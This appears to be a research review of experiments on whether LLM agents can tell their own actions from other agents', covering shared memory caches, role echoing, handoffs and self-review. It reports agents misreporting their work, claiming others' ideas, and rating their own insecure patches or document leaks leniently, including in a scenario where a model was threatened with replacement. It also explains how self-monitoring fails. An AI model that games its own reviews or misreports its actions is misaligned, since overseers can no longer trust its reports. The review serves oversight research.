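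Singh and colleagues added trials in which they did not alter the model's activity but gave it an odd prompt, such as one saying that it was obsessed with some concept. A model that inspects its own states should be able to tell an injection from an odd prompt. When Llama-3.1-70B could answer only "injection" or "nothing", it also called some odd prompts injections. When it had a third option for altered text, it did little better than chance, and Gemma 3 27B mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models may therefore notice that something is unusual without knowing whether the cause is internal. Singh and colleagues also cite evidence that models often can't identify the concept they noticed and guess a common word such as "apple".

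There is evidence that detection involves more than a tendency to answer yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms across a variety of prompts, and traces detection to a computation that emerges only in post-training and is spread over many internal features. Models may also hold more information than they report. In *Latent Introspection*, the internal activity of a 32-billion-parameter open model carried up to 52% of the information needed to identify which concept researchers had injected earlier, although its ordinary answers didn't reveal this. But Singh and colleagues point out that a sophisticated anomaly detector is still compatible with their explanation. They could not test the Claude models from the original experiment because outsiders had no access to them.

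The anomaly explanation fits the "bread" experiment less well. If Opus 4.1 had reacted only to strangeness, an added disturbance should have made it more likely to disown the inserted word, not less. The match between the pattern and the word evidently mattered. Opus 4.1 could still have inferred whether the word was its own, though, because an outside reader can also check whether a word fits what came before.

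Resolving this dispute would not establish who performed an action. Even with perfect access to a stored prediction, a model could learn only what it had been about to write. The text in the transcript could still have come from another source, even if it matched the prediction.

### Familiar text and copies of a model

These signals could help an investigator who has access to the models' probabilities work out which of several models wrote a long passage. In the dates.py example, the investigator could run both models on the transcript and compare their entropy on each turn. If agent B wrote a detailed test report, B's model should have lower entropy on it than the model behind A and C. A short test command would reveal much less, because almost any model could predict it. G. and Lindsey worked with answers to general questions, so someone would first have to check that the method works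 on tool calls and file contents.

Even then, low entropy would not show whether the agent will claim the text as its own. G. found that Llama-3.1-70B had very low entropy on famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence but almost never claimed to have written them. It also disowned its own summaries when the software had sampled their tokens extremely randomly. A model can therefore recognise text as familiar and still correctly deny writing it, and it can disown text it did write because that text is unlike its usual writing.

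Agents' roles could make them easier to tell apart, but only if the roles change how they write. G. had Llama write summaries as 22 characters and then asked it, in each character, whether it had written the others' summaries. Characters close to the default assistant, such as a librarian and a professor, tended to claim one another's work. More colourful characters were less consistent. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. Instructions to be a "developer" or a "tester" probably leave a model close to its default style, so A and C would probably mistake each other's prose for their own.

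Checking against a stored plan has the same weakness. Llama's plan for an answer was in its cache for the user's request, and any copy of the model that reads the same text will produce the same cache. If C inherits A's instructions along with the bug report, C's cache will contain the plan that led A to edit dates.py, and the check will wrongly attribute the edit to C. If C reads the report under a tester's instructions, it may form a different plan and correctly deny making the edit. But C would be just as likely to deny the edit if it had made it earlier under a developer's instructions.

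Developers could make copies of a model distinguishable by steering each one differently, which means adding a pattern to its internal activity, as Lindsey did with "bread". *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) poses the problem of identifying which of several steered variants of one base model wrote a text, using a model's internal activity as it reads the text. If each agent in a team had its own pattern, its text might carry a recognisable signature, but the pattern would also change how the agent writes and perhaps how well it works. Two runs of the same variant would still have the same signature.

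## Experiments with several agents in one context

Agents in a team usually exchange text, but developers have also begun to let one model read another's key-value cache directly. Researchers have mostly evaluated this method by whether it transfers the information successfully. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) asked instead whether a model that reads a partner's cache can still tell which information is about itself.

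### Two copies of a model with linked memories

In each of 600 episodes, two copies of one model received cards about choosing among four delivery plans. The cards listed each plan's cost, speed, reliability and emissions, and gave each copy a priority and a code word. In Xu's example, a copy called Lambda had to choose the fastest plan and a copy called Theta the most reliable one. Both cards also listed lowest emissions as the priority of Robin, a colleague who took no part. Only Lambda's card mentioned a $6 surcharge on Thursdays. Theta's card had a line about office hours instead, so that the cards had the same length and matched token by token.

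Lambda read its card and wrote one sentence choosing a plan, and Xu then saved Lambda's cache. Next, Theta read its own card and wrote its own choice. Xu opened the link only after this, so Theta drew on both caches while it wrote a short reflection and answered questions. Theta had read on its card that another participant was working on the same decision, but not that the two had linked memories.

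A language model looks back at earlier text through many attention heads, which weigh the stored entries by relevance and combine what they find. In every head, Xu mixed the two caches by this formula:

result = R_own + β × (R_partner − R_own), where β = w × Z_partner / (Z_own + w × Z_partner)

R_own and R_partner are what the head would read from each cache alone. Z is the total weight the head gives to the entries in a cache, before scaling, and w sets how much the partner's cache counts. If the two caches are equally relevant to the head, the partner's share β is one half when w is 1 and two thirds when w is 2. Setting w to 1 is the same as joining the two caches, which most published systems Xu examined do.

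Xu tested two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and linked each only to a copy of itself. With w at 1, the receiving copy gave the correct surcharge in every answer, so it was reading its partner's card. But when Xu asked which priority it had received at the start, Qwen named its partner's priority in 49.3% of answers and Llama in 49.1%. With w at 2, the rates rose to 95.8% and 85.1%. Neither model ever made this mistake without the link.

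Before the link opened, Qwen's Theta chose Plan Oak because 97% of its deliveries arrive on time. With the link at double weight, Theta wrote in its reflection, "I chose Plan Sage because it delivers the fastest", and gave Lambda's code word as its own. This confabulated agency occurred even though Theta's actual choice was still in its cache.

### Why the error rate was about half

A model that ignored which priority was its own would name its partner's about half the time, so an error rate near 50% does not show that the models partly knew which was theirs. Suppose a model that sees both "fastest delivery" and "lowest cost" answers "fastest delivery" 80% of the time. It will name its partner's priority in 80% of answers when its own is cost, and in 20% when its own is speed. Xu gave each priority to the receiver as often as to the partner, so the average is 50%, however strong the model's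 preference.

Xu checked this by swapping the two copies' priorities and adding the error rates from before and after the swap. The two rates should add up to 1 if ownership makes no difference, and to less than 1 if the model favours its own card. The sums were 0.99 for Qwen and 0.98 for Llama. Qwen, for example, did not choose "lowest cost" in 78% to 90% of answers, whichever copy held it.

Both models also confused information about other people. When the two cards gave Robin different priorities, the models repeated the version on the partner's card about half the time. They had evidently lost track of which card each line came from, including the line with their own assignment.

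Naming the owner in the cache hardly helped. Lambda's card already contained Lambda's name, and Xu also rewrote the card in the third person, so that it began "Participant Lambda was assigned". Qwen still mistook the priority for its own in 47.8% of answers, compared with 52.3% for the ordinary card in the same set of episodes.

A text message worked far better. Xu added Lambda's written reflection, signed with Lambda's name, after Theta's card, and neither model ever claimed Lambda's priority as its own assignment. Asked about Lambda's priority, Qwen answered correctly 95.2% of the time and Llama 86.6%. Without the signature, Llama still never claimed the priority as its own, but Qwen did in 14.6% of answers.

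The signed message is the most like a group chat of all Xu's conditions, so this result is encouraging for agents that communicate in text. But Theta received only one short message, separate from its own card, whereas an agent may have to sort out hundreds of interleaved actions. The unsigned message also influenced the models more than their reports of their assignment suggest, since both said in more than 40% of answers that they were now using the partner's priority. An agent can therefore adopt a colleague's goal while still remembering its own assignment.

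### Moving the partner's cache

A cache records the position of each token but not who wrote it. In the experiments so far, Lambda's entries had the same positions as Theta's, an arrangement that some published systems also use. Others place the foreign cache in front of the receiver's own. Xu imitated this second arrangement by shifting Lambda's entries back until the last one came just before Theta's first token, without changing their content. The table shows the results with w at 1:

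| Share of answers | Qwen, overlapping | Qwen, in front | Llama, overlapping | Llama, in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named the partner's priority as its own assignment | 49.3% | 5.0% | 49.1% | 43.4% |
| Named the partner's priority as the one it was now using | 48.4% | 6.5% | 49.5% | 5.8% |
| Correctly named the partner's priority when asked about the partner | 17.3% | 12.8% | 41.0% | 31.5% |
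| Correctly named both its own priority and the partner's | 4.7% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 11.1% |

Both models still gave the surcharge in every answer, so they were still reading the cache. To check whether the shift itself might have disturbed the models, Xu also linked each receiver to a copy of its own memory and shifted that copy. The receivers' answers about their own priority did not change, so the drop in Qwen's errors came from the position of the partner's cache.

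After the move, Llama nearly always said it was using its own priority, but in 43.4% of answers it still named its partner's priority as the one it had received. Xu could not explain this discrepancy. It shows that the same agent can give incompatible answers to "What are you working towards?" and "What did we ask you to do?"

The move made Qwen name its partner's priority less often, but did not connect that priority with the partner. Qwen named it less often both when asked about itself and when asked about Lambda. If Qwen had learned to tell the two memories apart, it should have named the partner's priority more often when asked about Lambda. Instead, it gave Robin's priority in 74.4% of those answers, up from 57.8%. Robin's priority was also its usual guess when it had no link at all. Llama named both priorities correctly no more often than it did without the link, when it had to guess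 its partner's priority.

The models were no better at noticing the link. With w set to 2, Qwen reported in 96.1% of answers that someone had inserted another participant's memory into its own, but it also reported this in 93.9% of answers when the inserted memory was a copy of its own. It could tell that something had changed, but not whose memory it was reading. Singh and colleagues suspected much the same of models that report injected thoughts.

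With w at 2, closing the link just before the questions reduced Qwen's false claims from 97.1% to 1.3%. Qwen therefore still had its own assignment, and the error arose mainly while it was answering. Xu recommends using signed text messages where ownership matters and tracking the source of each cache outside the model, which is also the purpose of signed records.

Both models are tiny by current standards, the task was artificial, and the questions were about assignments, not actions. Xu's most useful lesson for other experiments is that experimenters also have to ask the model about its partner. A falling rate of false claims is not enough to show that a model can tell who did what, because the model may be ignoring its partner more.

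### Agents that take on their partner's role

Agents can lose track of their roles even when their memories are separate. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) had a customer agent negotiate with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or business supplies. Each agent had its own instructions and tools, and they shared only their messages. The researchers call it "echoing" when an agent abandons its assigned identity and adopts its partner's language or aims. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began to talk like the seller and proposed a package, which the seller agent accepted.

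The study included more than 2,500 conversations, some of them between doctors and patients, and used GPT-4o to judge whether either agent had echoed. GPT-4o's verdicts matched those of human readers in 91.1% of a sample of 150. Among the models playing customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed most often, in 64% to 73% of conversations depending on what was for sale, while GPT-5 echoed in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o echoed in 58% of conversations when buying a car and 17% when buying supplies. Echoing typically began around the seventh or eighth turn. Models that reasoned before answering echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, slightly less than the 37.7% for models that did not.

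The researchers looked for echoing only in the conversations that ended in a completed deal, which were about 93% of the total. So a company that checked only whether its agents closed deals would have missed the problem, even though its customers might have got worse terms.

Telling the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests reduced echoing a little. Making agents state their role in a separate field with every message worked better, reducing echoing to 9%. That test covered only GPT models and Claude Sonnet 4, so the 9% figure can't be compared directly with the 70% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

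Customer agents echoed more often than sellers, whereas a general confusion between the two speakers should affect both sides about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may contain more examples of models acting for businesses. A customer agent that starts offering packages may therefore be returning to the familiar role of a helpful assistant. It might still be able to say correctly which side made the first offer, but the researchers measured the agents' behavior and did not ask them this.

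### Rewriting the transcript for each agent

One possible cause of such role confusion is the way software stores a conversation. If two agents share one history with fixed labels, a label that marks one agent's own messages marks the other agent's incoming ones. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, propose storing only who said what and producing a separate version for each agent just before it writes. If the stored history is a list of pairs (speaker, text), the rule for agent i is

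(speaker, text) → (SELF, text) if the speaker is i, and (PARTNER, text) otherwise

The words and their order stay the same. With more than two agents, the label can also say which partner spoke.

In the dates.py example, this rule would give agent C a transcript that labels the edit "partner A" and the test run "partner B". That would only work if the stored name identifies the particular agent run. If the software records the speaker just as "tester", it will label B's test run "self" in C's version and so introduce the false claim itself.

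Luo and Laban tested their proposal on conversations in which one model played a client with an invented personality and another responded. They used GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine pairings and changed only how the history was presented. Human readers found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary shared history, depending on the pairing, and in none with the rewritten history.

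The zero is less certain than it looks because Luo and Laban describe the human checks in two ways. A judge model still flagged 3% to 24% of the rewritten conversations. Luo and Laban say in one place that people read every rewritten conversation, and in another that people reviewed only those the judge had flagged. The second procedure could miss cases, since people found more echoing than the judge did in eight of the nine pairings when the agents had the ordinary history.

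Giving each agent its own version of the conversation also does not always seem to be enough. The agents in the sales negotiations had separate versions, and many of them echoed anyway. The different results could come from the models, the tasks or the explicit words "self" and "partner".

Such relabelling also works only if the model uses the labels. Li and colleagues found seven open models that recognised text under the assistant label as their own, and six that represented such text distinctly but did not recognise it when asked. Role probes by Ye and colleagues also suggest that a text's style can outweigh its label. Rewriting the history is worth doing because it removes a source of misleading information, but an agent may still overlook the correct information.

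### Mistaking a user's idea for one's own

An agent can also lose track of whose idea it is pursuing when the idea is in a correctly labeled user message. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond to bad advice. They gave a model the correct fixes for the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, had it write plausible but wrong diagnoses, and added these to the users' bug reports. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, solved 9% to 21% fewer tasks with the bad advice than without it.

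In their reasoning, some agents presented the user's diagnosis as their own hypothesis. For a bug in the Python library xarray, the planted advice was to change a method called "stack". Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote, "My gut feeling is that the issue lies within the stack method itself". Gemini 3.1 Pro described another planted suggestion as its "initial thought".

To measure this, Wu and colleagues used a language model in two stages. It first copied out every passage in which an agent attributed an idea, plan or mistake to someone, and sorted these into first-person claims, such as "my initial idea", and third-person ones, such as "the user suggested". It then judged which passages referred to the planted advice. As a baseline, the researchers repeated the procedure on runs of the same tasks without that advice, because agents sometimes arrive at the same wrong idea by themselves and a judge can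 mistake a similar-sounding passage for a match.

In both models analysed, first-person claims matched the planted advice more than twice as often as at baseline. This increase is good evidence that many of these supposedly original ideas came from the user's message.

However, not all of these claims show that the agent forgot the source. Someone persuaded by a colleague can honestly say "I think the bug is in the stack method". The coding also counted plans, such as "My plan is to rewrite the validate method", as first-person claims. Every planted suggestion began with "I think", so an agent may have partly copied the user's phrasing. The clearest errors are statements about where an idea came from, such as "my initial thought".

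These errors resemble those of people in Zindulka and colleagues' experiment who mistook a chatbot's idea for their own. But Wu and colleagues classified what agents wrote while working and did not ask them afterwards whose idea it was. An agent that casually writes "my gut feeling" might still answer correctly if the question made it look back at the user's message.

### What a successor takes over

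When one agent takes over a task from another, it has to continue from actions it did not perform, so handoffs are a good place to look for mistakes about who acted. Most studies of handoffs, however, measure how well the second agent does the task.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested how much of what an agent learns reaches its successors. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, and each game was played for eight rounds. In one condition, a single agent played all eight rounds and kept its whole history. In another, a new agent played each round and received only a 300-character note from its predecessor. All six models learned less with the notes, losing 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from experience. The loss was smallest for GPT-6 Astra, the strongest of the six.

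Two further conditions separated the causes. In one, each new agent received the complete record of earlier lives in place of a note. In the other, it received a 300-character note whose writer had read that record. The scores of GPT-6.1 Sol, out of five, on the ten games where it lost most were:

| What the agent playing the later lives had | Average score |
|---|---|
| Its own complete history | 4.24 |
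| The complete record of other agents' lives | 4.29 |
| A short note written from the complete record | 3.47 |
| A short note written from the previous note and one life | 1.65 |

The new agents with the complete record did as well as the agent that had played every life itself, even though the record left out the earlier players' reasoning. This agrees with the argument that a language model gets nothing from having acted that it could not get from reading. It also makes performance a poor test of whether an agent can tell its own actions from those of others, since an agent can make full use of a history regardless of whose it is.

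Of the 2.59 points lost with ordinary notes, 1.82 came from writing each note from the previous one. When a note by GPT-6.1 Sol left out a rule of the game, the next note included it only 14% of the time. A missing name would probably be even harder to recover, because a successor can rediscover a rule by playing but can't find out who first ran a test by running it again. If a team's history has to be short, it should therefore be safer to write each summary from the full record, which Liu recommends for other reasons.

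Summaries can also keep a fact but leave out what follows from it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one agent identify a condition that forbade an action, such as a missing approval for sharing a document. A second step passed this on to an agent that had to choose what to do. The condition lost its binding force in 76.7% of cases when the handoff deferred the matter to whoever was responsible for it, and in 97.2% after several rounds of summarising.

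Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding back the full description, which included the need to stop, the missing approval, the person who could give it and a safe alternative. The share of runs in which the receiving agent recognised the condition rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When they added back everything except who was responsible, the agents still took no forbidden actions. So an agent can behave correctly without being told who is responsible for what.

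*Do Not Restart* (2026) describes a successor that takes over after its predecessor has paid an invoice but before anyone has sent the receipt. To avoid paying twice, the successor needs to know that the payment went through. It would act the same way if it wrongly believed that it had made the payment itself, so avoiding a second payment doesn't show that it knows who paid.

Other handoff studies have the same limitation. *Handoff Debt* (2026) interrupted coding agents at 510 points and ran 6,120 takeovers, measuring how many tasks the successors solved and how much work they repeated. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) compared how well six receiving models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, performed tasks when given full histories, recent transcripts or organised summaries. These results can help a team choose how to pass on work, but they don't show whether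 agent C would tell the owner that it had edited dates.py.

When an agent takes over from another and has to decide whether earlier steps had permission, its behaviour could depend on who it thinks took them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that some agents continue a predecessor's plan although they resist the same objective when it is given as a direct request. They may treat a plan already in their history as approved, but the experiments could not distinguish this from a general tendency to finish work already under way.

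### Asking agents who acted

Several studies have come closer to examining responsibility. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), paired agents divided the credit for joint successes and the blame for joint failures, and in 74% of trials they chose the midpoint of the scale, an even split. This choice reveals little about whether an agent knows who did what, because an agent with a perfect record of both partners' moves could also think an even split was fair.

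*Audit Without Verification* (2026) had agents in a chain trace a fault to its source. In chains divided among six companies, the agents seemed to be protecting their own company. Claude agents found the source in 18.5% of cases when it was in their own company's part of the chain and in 63.8% when it was in another's. For GPT agents, the figures were 6.1% and 37.2%.

The difference came from the agents' positions in the chain. An agent in the company where the fault began was also close to the point where it entered, so it saw the fault arrive in its incoming material and blamed someone earlier in the chain. Accuracy varied just as much with position when a single company ran the whole chain, and at matching positions the company boundaries made almost no difference. An experiment on whether agents disown their own actions would also need to compare matching positions, since an agent's own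 actions tend to occupy particular places in its transcript.

Other research tries to identify which agent caused a team's failure. In the method described in *ASCon* (2026), a model outside the team reads the conversation and names the responsible agent and the step where it first went wrong. The agents themselves are not asked to account for their own actions. Every turn is labeled with its author's name, so the difficulty is finding the mistake rather than working out who acted.

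No published experiment appears to let several agents work through an ordinary shared transcript and then ask them which agent performed each action. The nearest substitutes are the software transcripts of Wang and colleagues, where one model had written all the assistant turns, and Xu's signed messages, which contained no actions. It is therefore unknown how often agents working in a team, whether they run on today's best models or older ones, claim another agent's actions as their own or deny their own actions.

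Researchers could run the missing experiment without access to a model's internals. They could stop a team of agents at random points and ask each agent who made a given edit or ran a given command, allowing "I can't tell" as an answer. They could then check the answers against an execution log, and vary whether the agents share a model, whether names appear beside the actions and whether a summary has replaced the history. They should also ask a model outside the team the same questions, to test whether the agents have any special knowledge of their own actions.

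## How a model judges an action it takes to be its own

Researchers can learn what a model treats as its own work without asking it who did the work. If a model rates the same action more favourably when the action appears to be its own, apparent authorship has influenced its rating. This leniency also matters in practice because many teams have a coding agent review its own changes before they accept them.

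### The same action in a different place

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate actions in three formats. In the baseline, a user message at the start of a new conversation presented the action. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and its rating in a single response. In the follow-up format, the action appeared in an earlier turn labeled as the assistant's, and the user then asked for a rating. Khullar and colleagues define self-attribution bias as a model rating an action as more correct or less risky because the format implies that the model performed it.

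The experiments covered ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In one task, the models wrote patches for SWE-bench bugs that a weaker model had failed to fix, and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests then showed which patches worked. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the working patch gets a higher rating than the failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh message, 0.89 in the same turn and 0.92 in the follow-up format. It therefore misordered about one pair in 100 when the patches appeared in a fresh message, and 8 to 11 when they appeared as its own work.

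The AUROC fell because the bias raised the scores of failing patches, where a reviewer is most needed, more than those of working ones. An equal bonus for every patch would not have changed their order, so the AUROC would have stayed the same.

For a second task, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' notes and encouraged unsafe practices, such as building database commands from unchecked input. They kept only the patches in which a model had followed this advice, so each contained a vulnerability. In one setting, self-attribution made a model five times as likely to approve such a patch.

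In a third task, models managed a company's email, were threatened with replacement, and could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh message, but at 0 when the leak appeared to be its own action. The opposite pattern, a higher rating for the model's own action, was five to ten times less common.

In some of the computer-use trials, models refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or replaced it with a safer one. Khullar and colleagues left these trials out, which is reasonable when measuring ratings. But some of the models that refused may have been disowning the action, so the experiment can't show how often models do this.

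The researchers also didn't ask the models who had written the patches. The ratings show that a model can act on implied authorship without stating it, and its statements might even contradict its actions. In the preference experiments by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 often called inserted text its own and then abandoned it, or called it foreign and followed it. An agent might likewise say that it did not write a patch and still review it leniently. Apparent authorship influenced how the models rated the patches, whereas Wang's group found that some models more readily claimed work as their own when it was successful.

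### When the prompt names the author

Telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. Khullar and colleagues presented identical insecure patches in fresh messages and described them as the model's own work, as another model's work, or without naming an author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by less than half a point out of ten across the three descriptions. Placing the model's own patch in an earlier assistant turn changed the ratings much more.

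Other evidence suggests that telling a model it wrote an argument can affect how it responds to that argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions and challenged their correct answers with an argument for a wrong one. Each model had written the argument itself earlier, on instruction. In half of the trials, the prompt added that the model had produced this reasoning in a separate session when asked the same question. This statement increased the share of correct answers that each model abandoned, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The share rose from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1 and from 64.3% to 83.0% for the small Qwen3.5-4B.

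The two results are compatible because one measures a rating and the other a change of answer. The added sentence also implied that the model had reached another conclusion before, which would give anyone some reason to reconsider. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't include a version that credited the argument to another model by name, so part of the effect could come from giving the argument any source.

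Khullar's group tested explicit statements only in fresh messages. A more useful test would put a patch under the assistant label, with a prompt attributing it to another model. Agent C is in this situation if its software passes on A's edit as an assistant turn but adds A's name.

### Format, familiarity or commitment

Khullar and colleagues had models rate one another's patches as well as their own. The leniency was concentrated on a model's own patches and often vanished for other models' work. This suggests that the conversation format alone doesn't explain it. If models were lenient only because a request in a fresh message prompts criticism and a follow-up question prompts reassurance, any patch in an earlier assistant turn should benefit. Changes to the wording of the baseline prompt, such as asking for a fair judgement, also had only minor effects.

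This comparison is good evidence against a pure format effect. According to an appendix, however, the rating model in the cross-model experiments was told that a different model had produced the output. If so, this could account for some of the difference.

Format may still contribute in some tasks. The self-attributing formats shifted some risk ratings in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had produced. But when ten models judged the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven were harsher on average if the format presented the essay as their own, including Gemma 3 27B, which was harsher by 2.4 points. The assistant label alone therefore doesn't reliably make a model lenient.

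Familiarity alone cannot explain the bias either. A model's own text is unusually predictable to it, but GPT-5's patches were just as familiar in the fresh message, where GPT-5 judged them almost perfectly. Familiarity would have to combine with position, which is plausible because Llama's own answers stood out most under the assistant label in G. and Lindsey's entropy measurements.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action commits the model to it and biases its later judgement, much as people defend their past decisions. However, when another model's patch is inserted as the assistant's own, the transcript commits the assistant to it just as much as to a patch it wrote. If commitment causes the bias, it seems to do so mainly when the patch also resembles what the model would have written.

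For the follow-up format, the researchers saved a patch and then placed it in an earlier assistant turn. Identical text leaves a model in the same state whoever wrote it, so a model's leniency toward its own work should extend to the work of other runs of the same model. Agent C would probably judge A's edit to dates.py leniently if the edit appeared under C's assistant label, because A runs on the same model. C would be less likely to judge B's work leniently.

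Position alone can have a large effect when nobody asks the model for a verdict. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer and let the model continue. One example was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui calculated a "blind spot" for each model:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

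A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error appears in its own turn instead of the user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after the same error in its own turn would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Accuracy depended on which turn contained the error, even though the models had not made these errors themselves.

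Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, in which assistants rarely correct themselves halfway through an answer. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and models trained to reason had a small blind spot or none. A model could learn to carry on after a mistake without identifying who made it. Tsui limits the claim to conversational role because the experiment can't separate an error's authorship from its position.

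Self-attribution bias probably has a partly different cause, because it did not change consistently when Khullar's group gave Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason about insecure code. The group also explicitly asked its models to judge the work, so they could not simply continue writing.

### Why ordinary tests can miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks actions for errors or danger, on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias, because the bias is often weak or absent when a model rates others' work. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in both the same-turn and follow-up formats, so a developer who saw only that result might conclude that the format was harmless. GPT-5 scored 0.89 and 0.92 on its own patches. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two sets of scores come from different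 raters, but GPT-5's score of 0.99 in a fresh message shows that it could do the task.

The follow-up format is simple and takes less compute than a new conversation, because the software can reuse the key-value cache from the transcript the model has already processed. But a new conversation removes the cue that the work is the model's own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that review in a new session worked better than repeated review in the session that had produced the work, although the reviews also differed in language. A new session also leaves out the earlier instructions and reasoning, so any of these differences could explain the improvement.

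Agents don't always favour their own work. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each reviewed 117 papers written by agents. Codex was the harshest reviewer of every author's papers and Kimi Code the most lenient, but Kimi Code did not rank its own papers first. Differences in the reviewers' general severity far outweighed any favouritism. An agent that approves its own code may therefore be lenient towards all code, which a team can check by having it review code written by others.

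It is uncertain how much self-attribution bias affects agents in use today. Khullar and colleagues studied single patches and short scenarios, not transcripts with many turns or histories compacted by software. The newest models they tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from August 2025. They also had few harmful actions that arose naturally, since the unsafe patches followed planted instructions and the email leaks came from a scenario designed to provoke them. The follow-up test would still work on current Claude models, which accept complete earlier turns.

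### Attachment to an earlier answer

Models can also stick to an answer because they see it as their own. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) mainly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Gemma first chose between two latitudes for a city. A second prompt either showed this answer or replaced it with "xx", then gave advice from another, invented model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma then gave its final answer.

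In another version, the prompt credited the first answer to a different model of similar size. The table shows how often the final answer differed from the first:

| Stated source of the first answer | First answer visible | First answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

Seeing the answer made Gemma much less likely to change it, but only when the prompt presented the answer as Gemma's own. When the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its own answer if that answer was visible. When the advice contradicted its answer, Gemma switched in 39.2% of cases if the answer was visible and in 85.0% if it was hidden.

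This attachment isn't rational, because seeing its own answer again gives a model no new evidence about the city. Another model's answer might provide some, yet it had no such effect. Some of this difference may come from a warning, in the prompt that credited the answer to another model, that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt contained no such warning about Gemma.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma was just copying what it saw. They asked it which of two numbers was even, a task it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer in 74.5% of cases but its real answer, when visible, in only 8.8%, so its responses still depended on the question. In a further experiment with invented cities, the prompt contained all the information needed to answer, and Gemma's attachment to its visible answer was about as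 strong. The attachment therefore doesn't arise just because a visible answer outweighs knowledge the model has to recall.

GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible to them. o1-preview changed its answer 18.1% of the time with the answer visible and 42.6% with it hidden. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang et al., 2025) found that this kind of bias increased when agents perceived that they were in control, and that it may be weaker in larger models.

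Gemma's results suggest that a clear statement of who wrote a text can sometimes outweigh its position in the transcript. The prompt told Gemma that it could see another model's answer "above", apparently in the place where its own answer had been, and Gemma's attachment to the answer disappeared. Telling C that A wrote the edit in its transcript might therefore make C a stricter reviewer. But choosing between two latitudes is very different from reviewing code, so this would need to be tested on real patches.

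### Credit and blame between partners

When two agents produce a result together, each could claim more credit for successes than blame for failures. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* measured this bias in 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task.

In a game, each member of a pair chose one of nine locations. Locations closer to a predator offered larger rewards but a higher risk of attack. The game placed both players at the midpoint of their choices, so they shared the outcome. Each player then rated their own share of the credit or blame from 0 (entirely their partner's) to 1 (entirely their own).

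On average, people gave themselves 0.081 more credit for rewards than blame for attacks, while agents gave themselves 0.031 more. This smaller self-serving bias doesn't show that the agents were much fairer, because they also used less of the scale. They mostly chose an even split, never took full responsibility, and each used an average of 2.2 of the five possible ratings, compared with 4.0 for people. Relative to the variation between individuals, the two biases were almost equal, at 0.43 standard deviations for agents and 0.48 for people.

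Among people, the bias came mainly from the more cautious partner, who took 0.469 of the credit for rewards but only 0.300 of the blame for attacks. Among agents, it came from the bolder partner, who took 0.656 of the credit and 0.568 of the blame, while the cautious partner took about the same share of each (0.434 and 0.430).

The prompt stated both partners' choices before every rating, so the agents did not have to work out who had done what. The agents' own past choices appeared only in a table inside the user's message, never as earlier assistant turns. Self-attribution bias depends so much on where an action appears in the conversation that agents might favour themselves more if they saw their choices as their own turns. Testing this would require another version of the experiment, which covered only one older model.

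## Deployed agents' reports compared with what they did

When a coding agent finishes a task, the person who assigned it usually reads the agent's short report, not the transcript. Researchers have recently compared thousands of these reports with records of what the agents did. They found many false and unsupported claims, but almost no one has checked whether agents take credit for each other's actions.

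A false report can arise in four ways. Suppose agent C tells the owner of dates.py, "I ran the tests and they all pass." C may have mistaken agent B's test run for its own. It may have invented a test run because such reports usually mention one. It may have misread the result, for example by looking only at the end of the output. Or it may have knowingly left out two failures.

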